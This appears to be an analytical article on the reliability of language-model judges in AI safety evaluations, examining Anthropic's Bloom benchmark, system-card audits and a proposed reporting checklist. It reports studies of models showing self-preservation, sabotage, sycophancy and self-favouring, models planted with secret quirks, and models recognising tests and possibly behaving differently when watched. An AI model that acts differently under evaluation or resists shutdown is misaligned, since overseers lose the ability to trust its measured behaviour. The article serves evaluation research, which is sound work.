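The report gives no figure for how well people agreed with one another, and the labels came from the team that built the tool. This makes it hard to interpret the 0.85 correlation between the scores of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. If the labels were perfect and the two judges shared nothing except the real behaviour, their scores should correlate at only about 0.64, the product of their correlations with the labels (0.86 × 0.75).

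The excess could come from errors the two judges share, since both are Claude models. It could also come from noise in the human labels, which would lower each judge's correlation with people without changing the correlation between the judges. A label reliability of about 0.75 would account for the whole excess. A second, independent set of human scores for the same 40 conversations would help show which explanation is right.

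Shared errors would matter here because a Claude judge is comparing Claude models with their competitors. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports that Google's guidance lists higher scores for related models among the known biases of judges. Bloom's results don't look like simple favouritism, as Opus 4.1 gave itself an elicitation rate of 85% for self-preservation. Still, the Bloom report doesn't describe rescoring the benchmark with another company's model, which would be the obvious test.

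### Models instructed to misbehave

Nobody knows the true rate of sycophancy in a commercial model, so Gupta and colleagues built targets with known behaviour. They gave a Claude model secret instructions to show one of ten quirks, such as flattery or defending inanimate objects, and ran Bloom on the model with and without these instructions. Neither the judge nor the model playing the user had access to the instructions.

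Bloom's scores distinguished the instructed model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten quirks. For defending objects, the elicitation rate was near 0% without the instructions and about 70% with them. The exception was self-promotion, where the ordinary model scored about as high as the instructed one. The researchers read the conversations and concluded that the ordinary model did promote itself that much. This explanation is plausible, but they reached it only after seeing the result.

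This is evidence about the whole system, from the scenarios to the final score, and few evaluations offer comparable evidence. But the test was easy, because the secret instructions used the same description of the quirk that Bloom received. The target was acting out the wording that the judge scored against, so even a poor definition of flattery would have passed. The differences were also mostly large, and none of the ten quirks was sabotage or self-preservation, which are two of the four behaviours in the benchmark.

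Anthropic separately compared Bloom with its own older evaluation, which ranked four Claude models by how much they favoured themselves. Bloom put the models in the same order. Four models can be ordered in 24 ways, so a match by chance is unlikely. But the researchers gave Bloom examples modelled on the older test, so the two methods aren't independent.

### Three repeats and a different conversation partner

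The error bars on Bloom's benchmark are standard deviations across the three runs. Bloom writes new scenarios for each run, so the error bars include variation between sets of scenarios, which would be missing if every run used the same prompts. But three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the observed value is 3 percentage points, the 95% interval for the true one runs from about 1.6 to 19.

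If the 300 conversations per model and behaviour are independent, two models with elicitation rates near 50% must differ by about 8 percentage points for the gap to be statistically significant. Many of the published gaps are much larger. If none of the 300 conversations scored 7 or higher, the 95% upper limit on the elicitation rate is about 1%.

All of this assumes that Opus 4.1 runs the conversations. In another experiment, four models each played the user in the same 50 scenarios for each of three quirks, with Opus 4.1 always as the judge. One quirk was growing steadily peppier as the conversation went on. With GPT-5 playing the user, the instructed model scored only about 1 point above the ordinary one. With the other three, the gap was about 6 points. A low elicitation rate can therefore mean that the model playing the user was bad at drawing the behaviour out, and the three repeats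 can't show this because the same model ran them all.

Settings affected the rankings as well. The researchers ranked four Claude models by self-favouring and measured how stable the ranking was with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every setting gives the same ranking. W was 0.66 when they varied the number of examples and 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation, but 0.38 when they varied how much the evaluating model reasoned. Four random rankings would give a W of 0.25 on average. Anthropic's summary calls the rankings largely consistent, which is too generous for the 0.38 result. The narrower claim that Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias is sound, because it did so under every setting.

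Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 repeatedly indicated that they might be in an evaluation. The three Claude models had some of the lowest rates of sycophancy and sabotage, but they may behave differently in conversations that don't look like tests. Grok 4 scored between 43% and 70% on all four behaviours, so recognising a test doesn't guarantee a low score. When the researchers removed conversations in which Sonnet 4.5 seemed to suspect a test, its rate of self-favouring rose slightly.

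The evidence supports the claim that some models show these behaviours far more often than others in scenarios written, run and judged by Opus 4.1, but it doesn't support precise rates, close rankings or conclusions about ordinary use. This evidence is still well ahead of common practice. In Anand's audit of papers that use language-model judges, only a fifth reported whether they had repeated the evaluation.

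### Later versions and current system cards

Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* is a later version of Bloom, rebuilt on Petri, Anthropic's tool for exploring a model's behaviour more broadly. The judge still gives the behaviour one score from 1 to 10, but it now also scores how realistic the scenario was and whether the target noticed it was being tested. Users can repeat each conversation several times. The introductory documentation gives no new validation results, and its example uses Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. The correlation of 0.86 was measured with Opus 4.1 and the old instructions, so anyone who follows the example needs new human labels to validate the judge.

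System cards, the reports that laboratories publish with their models, rely on similar judges. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September 2026 release of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an audit with about 4,100 sessions per model, drawn from about 2,100 scenarios. One model, Claude Mythos 5, judged every session on several dozen dimensions. The charts give averages with 95% intervals, and the card warns that the scores are "valuable primarily for comparing models".

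That warning is right, partly because the judge scores every session on nearly every dimension, relevant or not. If a new model's weapons score were 9 points higher (worse) in 10 of the 4,100 sessions, its average would rise by only 0.02. The share of sessions above a cutoff, or the number of severe cases, would show this change more clearly.

The intervals may also be too narrow. Two investigator models each ran the conversation scenarios, so many sessions come in pairs. If scores within a pair correlate at 0.5 and the calculation ignores the pairing, the intervals should be about a fifth wider. Intervals of this kind also don't account for the choice of judge, and the card's description of its audit method mentions neither regrading nor a comparison with human labels.

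In a useful check on judges, the card reports that Mythos 5.1 graded conversations slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them, the first model to do so since Opus 4.7. This implies that Mythos 5, the judge in the audit, did not show this bias, but it could still favour a familiar style without being told whose it was.

Scoring dozens of dimensions together may also make a judge less consistent. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) found that judges tend to be more lenient about a rule when it is part of a larger set. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged a response recommending melatonin for a ten-year-old when it checked only a rule on regulated advice, but not when it checked the response against a long document that included the rule. The inconsistency grew with the number of rules for every model tested.

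Anthropic's November card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, uses a cutoff much as Bloom does. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that a judge scored internal signs that the model recognised a test from 1 to 10, and 43% of the audit transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. This cutoff has a stated meaning, since a 6 requires a link between the recognition and something the model chose to do. But cheema objects that the card hardly estimates how far recognition changes the model's behaviour, which affects how to read all the other audit scores.

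OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95% intervals for some tests and warns that its graders, policies and datasets change over time, so scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones. The tables include older models for comparison. A reader who instead compared scores from different years' cards could mistake a change of grader for an improvement in safety.

### A reporting checklist

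The checklist below is ordered from the least extra work to the most, with the claim last because it depends on the other lines. The extra work is for an evaluation with 1,000 saved responses, and the labelling time is based on three people spending five minutes on each of 200 responses.

| Line | What to report | Extra work | Can single scores fill it in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Judge | Exact model version, full prompt and rubric, settings | None | Yes |
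| 2. Gradings | Number of gradings per response, number of missing grades | None | Yes |
| 3. Spread | Number of responses at each score, the cutoff, an error bar that allows for related prompts | None | Yes |
| 4. Regrading | Standard error of measurement, share of verdicts that change | 200 gradings | No |
| 5. Second judge | Counts of agreement and disagreement at the cutoff, any change in how the models rank | 200 gradings by another developer's model | No |
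| 6. Human labels | Agreement between labellers, sensitivity and specificity at the cutoff for each target model | About 50 hours of labelling | No |
| 7. Claim | What the scores support, and which conditions stayed fixed | None | Only for a claim about this judge's scores |

For line 5, *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. That is reasonable for a panel, although the outputs of two accurate judges will also be highly correlated.

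Line 6 takes the most work and can change the conclusion completely. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes the judges that monitor MagicSchool, a set of AI tools for schools. At first, only 0.6% of their flags were correct. The team softened the rubrics, chose a judge model for each check, and required repeated gradings to be unanimous before raising a flag. This raised the share of correct flags to 49%. The judges still caught every case in a set of extreme failures written to test them, but that doesn't show how many milder failures they missed. If the evaluator reports an internal-consistency coefficient, this line should also include Zhu's advice to compute it on the human labels as well.

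Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft US guidance on benchmarks, gives a useful rule for line 7: nobody should present a single run as proof of reliable capability. The rule is about AI agents that repeat a task, but the same caution applies to a judge that grades once.

An evaluator who graded each response once can fill in the first three lines from existing records. Line 7 might then read: "With this rubric, this version of the judge scored 12% of model A's responses at 4 or more, and 20% of model B's." An evaluator who saves the responses and records the judge's exact version can add line 4 later, but only while the provider still offers that version.
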